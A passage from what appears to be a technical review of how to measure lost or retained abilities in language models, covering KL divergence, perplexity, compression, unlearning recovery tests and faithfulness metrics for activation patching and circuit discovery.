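| MLP, selected on code | 0.02 | 0.58 | 3.2% | 0.22 | 85.4% |
| Attention, selected on code | 0.03 | 0.10 | 65.9% | 0.08 | 90.3% |
| MLP, selected on mathematics | 0.03 | 0.22 | 70.2% | 0.86 | 29.0% |
| Attention, selected on mathematics | 0.03 | 0.09 | 71.4% | 0.09 | 90.6% |

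Removing the MLP neurons selected on code left the model almost unable to write working Python. Accuracy on HumanEval+, a separate set of Python tasks, also fell from 83.5% to 1.2%. But on Wikipedia text, this intervention had the smallest KL of the four and raised perplexity by only 2.8%. On the programming text, KL was 29 times as large and perplexity rose by 77%.

Wikipedia perplexity was also misleading about the attention neurons. It fell by 2–3% after both attention interventions, although MBPP+ accuracy dropped by 16 points after one and 11 points after the other.

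The Wikipedia distances are low partly because the method spares neurons that matter for Wikipedia. The loss did not depend on that choice of text, since MBPP+ accuracy still fell to 3.7% when Wang and colleagues used general web pages to decide which neurons to spare. The experiment shows that a model can lose a skill almost entirely with little change on general text, but not that accidental damage often takes this form. This kind of loss is most concerning for an auditor when someone has removed a skill on purpose.

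A narrower experiment shows how dilution can occur within a single answer. Wang and colleagues removed neurons associated with Python comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops. The damaged model then had to write a function that squares every number in a list. Most of the tokens in its answer were fine, including a correct description of the function in English, but it left the loop out of the one line of code that mattered.

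Even on programming text, a higher KL did not always mean greater damage. In the table, a KL of 0.10 on MBPP+ came with a loss of 16 points, while a KL of 0.22 came with a loss of 12. The mismatch was much larger when Wang and colleagues removed five neurons per layer without sparing those used for Wikipedia text. Removing attention neurons produced a KL of 0.29 and reduced MBPP+ accuracy to 55.0%, while removing MLP neurons produced a KL of 1.40 but reduced accuracy only to 74.3%.

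The second model scored zero on HumanEval+, which is hard to reconcile with its 74.3% on similar tasks in MBPP+. The paper does not establish whether the model's programming ability was more fragile than its MBPP+ score suggests or the model had stopped writing answers in the form that HumanEval+ expects.

### Knowledge and reasoning after compression

Compression can also damage abilities that the usual checks barely test. According to *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), developers often test compressed models with WikiText perplexity and multiple-choice knowledge questions. The paper compared seven compression techniques on more than 40 datasets and found that models generally kept their factual knowledge much better than their ability to reason in several steps.

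| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4% | 76.8% | 30.2% |
| Weights quantized to 4 bits (GPTQ) | 61.4% | 71.6% | 19.8% |
| Half the layers removed, then retrained on the original's outputs | 60.9% | 30.0% | 5.6% |
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 40.6% | 19.5% | 7.6% |

The third row is the clearest example. A developer who checked only MMLU would see a loss of half a point, although the model had lost most of its ability to solve school mathematics problems. Even the 4-bit model, whose MMLU score did not change, lost about a third of its MATH-500 score. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that small errors accumulate over long chains of reasoning.

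Scores held up better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the paper attributes this to the test's multiple-choice format. But the original model scored only 33.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its score had little room to fall.

The size of the loss also depended on the model. After the same Wanda pruning, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 79% of its average reasoning score, while Llama-3.1-8B kept 40%.

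These comparisons are between different kinds of task, so they show that knowledge tests can miss a loss of reasoning, but they don't show that KL would miss it. Khanal and Capone's pruning results come closer to testing whether an average over text can miss a lost ability, because perplexity barely changed while task scores fell sharply.

Pruning methods use sample text to decide which weights to keep, so the choice of text can cause the loss of an ability as well as hide it. Von Rad and colleagues chose samples that involved reasoning, which improved reasoning in pruned models by up to 50% relative to the usual procedure.

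### Editing a single fact

The choice of text matters even more in knowledge editing, because the editor wants a large change on some prompts and none on others. For example, someone might edit a model to place the Louvre in Rome, then measure KL divergence on 1,000 prompts.

| Subject of the prompts | Number | KL per prompt (nats) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the Louvre | 10 | 5 | intended change |
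| Other landmarks in Paris | 40 | 1 | probable side effect |
| Anything else | 950 | 0.001 | negligible change |

The mean KL is 0.091 nats, and more than half of it comes from the change the editor wanted. A cleaner edit, with a KL of 9 nats on the Louvre prompts and 0.001 on all the others, would have the same mean. An auditor's judgment of the first edit would also depend on the prompts tested, since it would accurately be called harmless on the unrelated prompts and careless on the other Paris landmarks.

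An audit therefore needs a separate KL figure for each group of prompts. For the Louvre prompts, it also needs to check the model's answers, because a large KL shows that the model has changed but not that it now outputs "Rome".

Perplexity on general text can reveal collapse, since a thoroughly broken model predicts all text badly. A normal value makes collapse unlikely but does not rule out damage to neighbouring facts. High perplexity can also be a false alarm. When Wang and colleagues removed five MLP neurons per layer without sparing those used for Wikipedia, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 741%, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell only from 94.4% to 92.8%.

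### Which remedies have evidence behind them

In the neuron experiments, measuring the distance on text from the domain of interest revealed a loss of programming ability that did not show up on Wikipedia text. This approach works best for large, localized losses. KL on responses to instructions was among the 14 variants that failed to rank near-baseline quantized models. The auditor also has to think of the right domain in advance, and should report each domain separately, because averaging them would dilute a localized loss again.

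Tail percentiles can miss a narrow loss. If a loss affects one token in 1,000, those tokens fill only a tenth of the worst 1%, so the 99th percentile barely moves. The auditor would have to look beyond the 99.9th percentile, where ordinary uncertain tokens may also have large distances. Nikolić and colleagues found no advantage in the 90th or 99th percentile for ranking quantized models, but they did not test narrow losses. Reading the tokens in the tail may be more useful, though this is still only a proposal. In a sample of 500,000 tokens, the worst 0.1% is 500 tokens, and an auditor could check whether many of them involve the same subject or skill.

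There is strong evidence for restricting the average to decisive tokens in long documents. Fang and colleagues' results favour selecting those tokens over giving them more weight. This may be because decisive tokens are so rare that extra weight has little effect on the average. If they make up 1.42% of a text and each counts five times as much as any other token, they still carry less than 7% of the total weight. Five was the maximum weight in Fang and colleagues' training experiments.

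Selecting only key tokens leaves few to average, so the result can be noisy. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found only 3,920 key tokens in 50 government reports, and one report had none. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excludes texts with fewer than ten key tokens because their perplexity on those tokens was occasionally extreme.

The selection must also suit the ability. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) applied the long-document method to short passages of written reasoning. The method's rank correlations were 0.60 and 0.62 under different settings, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The passages were too short for distant context to matter much.

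In an audit, the reference model or another capable model should choose the tokens. A changed model that could no longer use distant text would identify few key tokens or none, because it would gain nothing from the full document. The auditor could then compute KL between the original and changed models on the chosen tokens alone. This is a natural extension of Fang and colleagues' method, but they tested perplexity across different models, not KL before and after an intervention.

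## Large shifts that leave the ability intact

A model's output probabilities can change substantially without the model losing any ability. The simplest example is sampling temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax, so higher temperatures flatten the distribution and lower ones sharpen it. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1. Doubling the temperature has the same effect as taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to sum to one, which gives about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

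| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token | KL from temperature 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Under greedy decoding, the model would write the same text at all four temperatures and get the same score. Yet a mean KL of 0.07 is above both cut-offs (0.064 and 0.027 nats) that Nikolić and colleagues used to separate near-baseline models from heavily compressed ones.

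Temperature matters if the model samples its answers. Doubling it lowers the chance of the most likely token from 70% to 52%, but the user can undo this by restoring the original setting. Halving the original temperature produces a larger KL divergence than doubling it. It also makes the most likely token even more likely, which is an improvement if that token is correct.

An intervention can accidentally change a model's confidence if it scales all the logits by a similar factor. To check for this, an auditor can find the single temperature that brings the changed model closest to the reference and report the KL before and after the adjustment. If the KL almost disappears, the intervention mainly changed the model's confidence.

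### Style

Alignment tuning, which turns a model trained only to continue text into a chat assistant, causes a much more complicated shift. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examined which tokens the tuning affects by having the chat version of Llama-2-7B answer 1,000 instructions greedily, then checking how the base model ranked each token of the answers. It ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three.

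The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly words such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot", which set the tone, organize the answer or begin a refusal. Words that carried facts were mostly the base model's first choice too. The two models differed most at the start of an answer, and the KL divergence between them fell as the answer went on.

The chat model's most probable token differed from the base model's at 22.3% of positions. By Felicio's conversion factors, a compressed model whose most probable token changed that often would have a KL divergence of at least 0.15 nats. But the chat model is the better assistant, because base models often repeat the question or make up further questions.

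Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment tuning mainly teaches a style, while the knowledge comes from the base model. They supported this by giving base models a fixed prompt with three example answers in the style of an assistant. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or surpassed the tuned versions on the test instructions, with no change to their weights.

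*ADEPT* (2025) later applied the same ranking method to models that had received further training to add specialist knowledge. After ordinary full training, 75.6% of tokens were unshifted and only 5.6% had ranked below third. Training intended to add knowledge therefore shifted about as few tokens as training that mostly changed style, so a small share of shifted tokens is not enough to tell whether a model has gained knowledge or mostly changed its style.

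*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, tested whether the shifted tokens mattered. The team compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it, DAPO and SimpleRL, trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, the next-token distributions were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. The team then had one model write a solution and substituted the other model's tokens only where the two distributions differed strongly.

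| Model writing the solution | Source of substituted tokens | Tokens changed | Accuracy without substitution | Accuracy with substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Most of the base model's substituted tokens looked reasonable, and many seemed interchangeable with the ones they replaced, but they still led to wrong solutions. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from reading the affected tokens that a shift only changed the wording. A better test is to restore the reference model's tokens at the most divergent positions. If the score does not change, those shifts probably did not matter for that task.

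Style can also affect correctness directly. In examples from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), a base model tended to answer immediately and was sometimes wrong. Changing a few opening and linking words made it work through the problem in steps, and its answers became more reliable. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also argues that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier findings about alignment suggested.

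Some of the distance can come from wording that adds little. *The Imitation Game* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on reasoning and mathematics tasks. Both methods worked, but supervised fine-tuning disturbed the original distribution much more. Many of the tokens it shifted were terms such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid", which reflected the phrasing of the training problems.

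### Answer format

A change in answer format can make a model appear to lose or gain knowledge. The Qwen models tended to write out reasoning on MMLU questions that required only a letter. Quantization did not cause this, but it may have changed how much the reasoning lowered their scores. Nikolić and colleagues found that MMLU scores tended to rise with KL across the 28 Qwen models, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Across the 41 Devstral models, which did not have this problem, the correlation was −0.89.

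The most damaged Qwen models may have gained points because heavier compression made some of them less likely to reason before answering. Although that reasoning is useful, skipping it would have made them more likely to output the letter that the software expected. Nikolić and colleagues did not test this explanation, but heavier compression is unlikely to have improved the models' general knowledge.

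The answer format can matter as much in an unaltered model. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala et al., 2025) reports that Llama-2-70B scored about 69% on MMLU when it answered directly and about 43% when it had to write out its reasoning first. An intervention that switched the model from answering directly to reasoning first could lower its score by about 26 points without removing any knowledge.

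### Language

*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) studied interventions meant to help models reason in many languages. The interventions weaken language-related activity in the middle of the network and strengthen it near the output. The study tested 37 versions on Qwen2.5-7B, using 250 school mathematics problems in eleven languages, and measured whether each answer was correct, in the language of the problem, or both.

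| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Correct | Right language | Correct and in the right language |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Intervention with the highest accuracy | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Intervention with the highest joint score | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

The most accurate version answered about a fifth of the problems in the wrong language. Its mathematics had not got worse, but it would be less useful to someone who needed the answer in Thai. Of the 37 interventions, 12 improved accuracy but only 3 improved the joint score. Punglia and colleagues chose the best joint score on the same problems they used to measure it, so the 1.6-point gain needs confirmation on new problems.

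Some of the gains in accuracy may have come from shorter answers. The test cut off every response at 512 tokens, and without any intervention 79% of the Telugu responses and 37% of the Bengali ones reached that limit. English answers usually need fewer tokens than Telugu ones, so a model that switched to English could finish more of its solutions.

Changing the prompt alone had a similar effect. When the worked examples and the cue for the answer were in Chinese, Qwen2.5's accuracy on problems in nine other languages rose by 3.4 points, while the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points.

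In another model, GLM-Z1, such a loss was reversible. English examples raised its accuracy from 70.8% to 77.3% but reduced the share of answers in the language of the problem to only about 18%. Punglia and colleagues kept the English examples and added an explicit instruction to answer in the original language. Accuracy was then 74.6%, and 97.0% of answers were in the right language, more than with the original prompt, so GLM-Z1 could clearly still write in those languages.

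A distance would be hard to interpret in these cases. Switching from Thai to English could produce a very large KL at the first word of an answer. But if an auditor scored both models on a Thai answer, the KL at later positions might be almost normal, because a model given half a Thai sentence will usually continue in Thai. The mean KL would then depend heavily on the length of the answer, and would not show whether the model could still do the mathematics.

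### Removing layers and briefly retraining

The model still works after all these changes of form, and a better prompt or marking scheme can show this. An intervention can also leave a model unable to answer under any ordinary prompt, even though most of what it needs is still in its weights. Brief retraining can reveal this, as Gromov and colleagues found when they removed whole layers from language models.

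Each layer adds its output to a running total that passes through the network. If a block of layers barely changes the direction of that total, later layers may still work without the block. Gromov and colleagues therefore found the block whose input and output were most similar, removed it, and briefly retrained the model on ordinary web pages. They also tried a simpler method, removing the deepest layers except the last one. The table shows the results for Llama-2-70B. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU.

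| Layers removed | Retrained | MMLU accuracy | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar block | no | stable at first, then a sudden fall to chance | rises sharply at about the same point |
| Most similar block | yes | stable until 40–50% of layers are gone, then falls to chance | rises slowly, with no jump |
| Deepest layers | no | falls quickly to near chance | rises rapidly from the start |
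| Deepest layers | yes | close to the other retrained model | close to the other retrained model |

Gromov and colleagues removed a model's deepest layers, and before any retraining it appeared to have lost both its general knowledge and its ability to predict text. Brief retraining restored most of both, as long as not too many layers were missing. They conclude that the retraining repaired the mismatch between layers that had not been connected before, and did not teach the model new knowledge. The web pages used for retraining contain some of the facts that MMLU tests, but the model is unlikely to have relearned dozens of academic subjects from so little text.

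Once about half of the layers were removed, retraining no longer restored MMLU accuracy. The loss on web text rose only slowly, even with 80% of the layers removed. An auditor who relied on that loss would miss the collapse in question answering, just as average perplexity can hide drops in other narrow abilities.

The retraining also worked less well on some tasks than on others. Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K and at HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, as soon as any layers were removed. Long answers alone do not explain the decline, because scores on MMLU with written reasoning stayed fairly stable.

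Von Rad and colleagues also found a drop in mathematics performance after removing layers from a Llama model. The retrained model kept its MMLU score but lost more than half of its GSM8K score. A low score after retraining is better evidence of a real loss than a low score before it, but it doesn't show that the loss is permanent, since more retraining, or retraining on mathematics, might restore more of the ability.

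### Measuring unlearning against the right reference

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of particular training data, or a body of knowledge, from a trained model. A model trained from the start without the unwanted data is a better reference for judging success than the original model, which is the wrong standard because the purpose is to move away from it.

In *Attribute-to-Delete*, Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) compare unlearned models with retrained ones using a distance they call the KL divergence of margins. They trained 100 image classifiers without the unwanted images and applied an unlearning method to produce another 100. For each image, they recorded every model's margin, a single number for how decisively it classifies the image. They then computed the KL divergence between the two sets of margins. A value of zero means the unlearned models are indistinguishable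 from the retrained ones on that image.

Using a retrained model as the reference guards against removing too much. Suppose the data to be removed includes a photograph of a cat. The original model gives the label "cat" a probability of 0.99, and a model retrained without the photograph still gives it 0.90, because it has learned from other cats. An aggressive unlearning method might reduce the probability to 0.01. In a simplified version of the measure, the KL divergence from the retrained model's label probabilities is 0.14 nats for the original model and 3.8 nats for the aggressively unlearned one, so the original model is closer to the reference.

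Georgiev and colleagues found that many earlier methods often performed worse overall than leaving the model alone. These methods push up the model's error on the unwanted examples, with no way to determine where to stop. Georgiev and colleagues' method predicts what a retrained model would output and trains the model towards that prediction. It came close to full retraining, although it was less accurate on the worst-affected images.

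The measure also detects a failure that a popular alternative misses. The alternative tests whether an attacker can tell unlearned examples from new ones. A model reduced to random guessing passes this test because it performs equally badly on every example, but its margins are very different from those of a properly retrained model.

The experiments used image classifiers small enough to retrain hundreds of times. For a large language model, retraining even one reference model may be too expensive. Matching outputs also do not prove that the information has left the weights, since two models can behave alike on the tested examples and still differ in what further training would reveal.

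### Tests of whether knowledge returns

Prompting alone can recover some supposedly unlearned knowledge. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) tested two unlearning methods for language models. Adding five worked examples to the prompt, or rephrasing the questions in simple ways, sometimes increased accuracy on the removed material more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored performance almost completely.

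Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that distinguishes recovering knowledge from teaching it again. They used facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After applying an unlearning method to all the facts, they retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the rest. If accuracy on the rest returned, the model must have retained those facts, because the retraining had not supplied them.

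They define the recovery rate as the unlearned model's accuracy after this retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in the original training, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods they tested on Llama 3 8B. This figure covers unlearned versions whose performance on other knowledge fell by no more than 5%.

Deeb and Roger increased the strength of one unlearning method until accuracy fell to 25% even on the knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Retraining still brought back much of the knowledge they had tried to remove. Before that retraining, both a distance measure and a task test would have indicated a severe loss.

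The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers added by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, and since the original model's accuracy cannot exceed 100%, these unlearned models must have scored below 35% after retraining. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached as much as 31.2% after the same retraining, so there was little sign of remaining knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is easier to reverse, and warn that tests based on it may make unlearning look more reliable than it is.

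They also checked that their test could detect knowledge they knew was present. They trained a model to 98% accuracy on birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of the answers by changing only the second half, which left the stored information untouched. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%.

### What a low score can show

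A low score after an intervention shows that the model fails the task with that prompt and scoring method. For someone who will use the model in exactly that way, the loss is real even if the ability remains in the weights. The score is much weaker evidence of what the model could do if someone prompted it differently or retrained it.

If accuracy returns in a recovery test without the model having a chance to relearn the answers, the knowledge was still there. A failure to recover is less conclusive, because the knowledge may be gone or the test may have been too weak. Deeb and Roger note that their test could fail against a method that hid each fact in a different part of the network, because recovering some facts would not help recover the others.

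Two comparisons make a recovery test easier to interpret. The original model should go through the same retraining, which shows how high the score could be. A model that never had the knowledge should do so too, because retraining can improve guessing or teach the answer format. The auditor can then calculate

share recovered = (changed model − ignorant model) / (original model − ignorant model)

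where each term is a score after retraining. This avoids giving credit for guesses. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, an ignorant model scores 25%, and the changed model scores 52.8%. The plain ratio of 52.8 to 60 gives a recovery rate of 88%, but only 79% of the original's advantage over guessing has returned.

Facts are easier to test this way than skills. An auditor can retrain a model on one set of dates and test it on another, but training it on some programming problems will teach it to solve others. For a skill, the best available test may be to compare how quickly the changed model learns it with how quickly a similar model that never had it does. If the changed model learns much faster, some of what the skill requires probably survived the intervention. If both learn at the same rate, this is reasonable evidence that the intervention removed the skill,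 at least as far as that kind of retraining can detect.

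## Choosing a metric for ablation and activation patching

Researchers who study a network's components usually start by asking whether a particular component takes part in a particular task, which is a narrower question than whether the model has lost an ability. They alter the component, compare the outputs before and after, and add it to the proposed circuit if the difference exceeds a threshold. The result depends on how they measure the difference and what they replace the component with.

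### One audit, four metrics

The most studied test case is indirect object identification (IOI). The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". To audit one attention head, a researcher runs the model normally, then runs it again with the head's activation taken from a sentence in which a third name replaces the second "John". The researcher then compares the two next-token distributions.

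KL divergence compares the whole distributions, answer probability measures only the probability of "Mary", and accuracy measures whether "Mary" is still the top choice. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference equals ln[p(Mary)/p(John)] because the softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total, so it does not depend on the other tokens' logits.

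Suppose the researcher ablates three heads, one at a time, and gets the following results. For simplicity, the example treats all other names as a single token.

| | Unmodified | Without head A | Without head B | Without head C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.92 |
| "John" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Other names | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| "the" | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
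| KL (nats) | 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Logit difference | 2.64 | 0.41 | 2.64 | 4.52 |
| Top choice | "Mary" | "Mary" | "the" | "Mary" |

Head A helps the model tell the two names apart, head B makes names in general more likely, and head C makes the correct answer less likely. KL is almost the same whichever head is ablated. Answer probability distinguishes C from the other two, but not A from B. Accuracy changes only when B is ablated, and even that change would disappear if the researcher scored the answer by comparing only "Mary" with "John". Only the logit difference distinguishes all three, because it falls when A is ablated, stays the same for B and rises for C.

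*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, by Zhang and Nanda, recommends the logit difference partly because it excludes heads like B, which do not help the model choose between the names. That makes sense for studying how the model chooses, but an auditor who wants to know what the model can still do should care that it now writes "the". The logit difference would also miss an ablation that made the model answer "Sarah" if the probabilities of "Mary" and "John" fell by the same proportion.

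### How the metric changes the components found

Zhang and Nanda compared the metrics on the IOI circuit that earlier researchers had found in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on 500 sentences in which the second "John" had been replaced with "Mary", then restored each head's activation from the original sentence, one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average.

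The known circuit includes two negative heads, which, like head C, lower the model's performance. KL and logit difference detected both, but answer probability missed one. In the altered sentences, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. The missed head lowered it by 0.022, less than the 0.027 needed for detection. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the answer's probability started at 0.0005, and answer probability detected neither negative head. Logit difference could still detect both.

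The choice of which words to alter had a larger effect than this difference between metrics. Three heads in the circuit, called name movers, copy the answer to the output. When Zhang and Nanda altered the second "John", answer probability and logit difference each detected only one of them. When they altered the first two names, almost every combination of methods detected all three.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, made KL divergence the default criterion for an automatic search. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the model's output and works backwards through the connections, or edges. It replaces the activation on each edge with one from an altered prompt and measures the KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the reduced one. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a set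 threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On a task of completing a range of years, ACDC kept 68 of the about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

Conmy and colleagues then tested how well ACDC, under different settings, recovered published circuits. In the table, a score of 1 means the search perfectly separated the published edges from the rest, and 0.5 is roughly chance. The task metric is the logit difference for the names and Python documentation tasks, and a probability difference for the years task.

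| Task | KL, activations from altered prompts | Task metric, activations from altered prompts | KL, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| Completing a range of years | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Completing Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |

KL divergence suits circuit search because it needs no labeled answers and is lowest when the circuit's outputs match the model's. A search that maximizes the logit difference can overshoot, because a partial model can give the right name a larger logit advantage than the full model does. In one early run, the logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0, compared with 3.55 for the published circuit.

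Conmy and colleagues called KL the "least flawed" of the metrics they tried. The evidence for this is mixed. A second search method did better with KL on the names task, but did about equally well with either metric on the other two tasks. Even with KL, ACDC recovered the negative heads only at very low thresholds. The published circuits are also an imperfect standard, because they may include unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

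### Why gradient shortcuts fail with KL

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge whose activation would change from z to z′, the estimate is

estimated effect = (z′ − z) · (gradient of the metric at the unmodified model)

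The estimate extends a straight line from the metric's slope at the starting point. With KL as the metric, that slope is zero, so the estimate is zero for every edge, no matter how important the edge is.

To see why, let t run from 0 for the original activation to 1 for the replacement, and let q(i) be the probability of token i at each stage. The slope of the KL is

d KL/dt = −Σ p(i) q′(i) / q(i)

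where q′(i) is the rate at which that probability changes. At the start, the model is unmodified, so q(i) equals p(i) and the slope reduces to −Σ q′(i). Probabilities always add up to one, so their rates of change add up to zero. The KL is at its minimum there, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum. Unlike the rounding errors that Yang and colleagues found in measured edge scores, this failure would remain with perfect arithmetic.

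*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) corrects the estimate with integrated gradients, which average the slope at several points between the two activations. Suppose a model gives two names a probability of 0.5 each, and replacing an edge shifts their logit difference by 2. The probabilities become about 0.88 and 0.12, and the true KL is 0.434 nats.

| Fraction of the replacement | Shift in logit difference | Slope of KL per unit of shift |
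|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.099 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.190 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.269 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.332 |

The original method uses only the first row and estimates zero. The five slopes average 0.178, and multiplying that by the full shift of 2 gives an estimate of 0.36. More points would bring the estimate closer to 0.434.

In a real network, the method blends the two prompts' token embeddings (the vectors that represent their tokens) and computes gradients at each blend. Hanna and colleagues found that five blends were enough. Averaging the gradients also helps with other metrics, because a logit difference can happen to be flat at the original activation too. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits found this way matched the model's behaviour at least as well as those from the original shortcut, but measuring each edge exactly sometimes gave better circuits.

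### What to put in the component's place

Ablation replaces an activation with another value, and the replacement can cause damage that has little to do with the component's function. Later layers learned to process the activations that occur in normal use, so a very different value may make the output worse even when the component did nothing useful for the task.

| Replacement | What it removes | Main problem |
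|---|---|---|
| Zeros | everything the component supplies | zero may be far from any normal activation |
| Random noise on the input | whatever the noise obscures | can disrupt unrelated computations |
| Average over a set of prompts | what varies between those prompts | the average may never occur naturally |
| Activation from another prompt (resampling) | what differs between the two prompts | brings in information from the other prompt |

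Zhang and Nanda found signs of such disruption when they added noise to the repeated name in IOI sentences. On normal sentences, the name movers' attention to the right name averaged 0.58. With noise, it fell to 0.26, close to the 0.21 on the wrong name. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that normally guide the name movers. This recovered the entire logit difference when they had swapped names, but only about half when they had added noise, so the noise had apparently damaged other parts of the mechanism too. It also made one early head, which normally helps with the task, look harmful.

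Zero ablation can cause similar problems, but mean ablation and resampling have a different flaw. They preserve anything that is the same on every prompt, so a component that always supplies the same essential signal will seem unimportant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from a tiny transformer built to calculate what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same on every input, so resampling leaves the signal intact, while zero ablation destroys it.

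Conmy and colleagues had counted that edge as part of the true circuit, so search methods that used resampling appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues counted only the edges that matter under resampling, all three search methods recovered the circuit perfectly. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking position is part of the task. Similarly, zero ablation on IOI tests a circuit that also has to determine that a name comes next, while mean ablation mostly leaves that information in place.

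If zeroing a component's activation hurts performance but resampling it does not, the component may supply a constant signal, or the zeros may have disrupted later layers. If replacing the zeros with the component's average activation restores performance, its variation between prompts was not essential. This test does not show whether the model used the constant signal or only needed a normal-looking input.

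### From faithfulness scores to shared benchmarks

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how closely the remaining model behaves like the full model. They call this similarity faithfulness. The original study of the IOI circuit divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's and reported 87%.

Miller and colleagues showed how much this figure depends on the procedure. The original researchers described their circuit as a set of edges but ablated whole components. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specified, the median score was well above 100%. Replacing activations with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and averaging over a larger set of prompts raised the score. Some combinations of choices gave scores below 0%.

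The percentage of the full model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the averages gives 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Prompts on which the full model's logit difference is barely above zero can produce very large percentages, and Miller and colleagues found some in the tens of thousands. The IOI circuit matched the model reasonably well on average but not on many individual prompts.

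These papers came out while every research group still chose its own test. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, proposed a common benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with four tasks and five models. It scores a circuit C by a normalized logit difference:

faithfulness = [LD(C) − LD(nothing)] / [LD(model) − LD(nothing)]

Here LD is the logit difference between the answer to the original prompt and the answer to an altered one, and "nothing" means the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model.

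Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarize the resulting curve with two metrics. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. A small circuit with a faithfulness of 1.3 favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which improves the CPR but worsens the CMD, because 1.3 is 0.3 above 1. CPR therefore measures how well a method finds the components that help the model do the task, while CMD measures how closely the circuit reproduces the strength of the model's preference for the answer. CMD is a distance only in this narrow sense, since it compares logit differences and leaves out the rest of the distribution.

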